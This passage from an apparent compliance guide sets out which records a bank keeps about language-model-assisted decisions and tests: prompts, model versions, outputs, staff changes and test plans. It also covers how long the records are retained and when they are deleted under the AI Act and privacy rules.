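The records fall into two sets, one for live decisions and one for the tests:

| Record | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt as sent, with any hidden instructions, retrieved documents and staff notes | Rerun the case without having to rebuild the prompt |
| The model's exact version, its settings and the time of the call | Separate a change of wording from a change of model |
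| The raw output, and the decision that the software took from it | See whether a mistake came from the model or the software |
| Every other call on the same case, with the reason for it | Find answers that staff discarded |
| Any change that an employee made to the decision | See who decided what |
| The test plan and limit, with dates and names | Check that they came before the results |
| Every reworded case, including rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them | Judge whether the versions were equivalent |
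| Every answer in the test, case by case | Recalculate the rates and intervals |
| A history of changes to the model, template and software | Match a decision to the test that covered it |

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. The bank should keep the records of a decision for at least as long as the customer can challenge it. Because prompts contain personal data, the bank also needs a date for deleting them. Morrison Foerster lists data minimisation, retention and deletion among the privacy points in the OCC's framework. The bank can keep test records longer if it removes names and account numbers. It should remove them before the test, so that the records match the prompts the model received.

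A vendor may retire a model before a disputed decision reaches court. Nobody can then test whether rewording the customer's letter would have changed the model's answer, so the bank will have to rely on the saved output and any tests it ran while the model was available.
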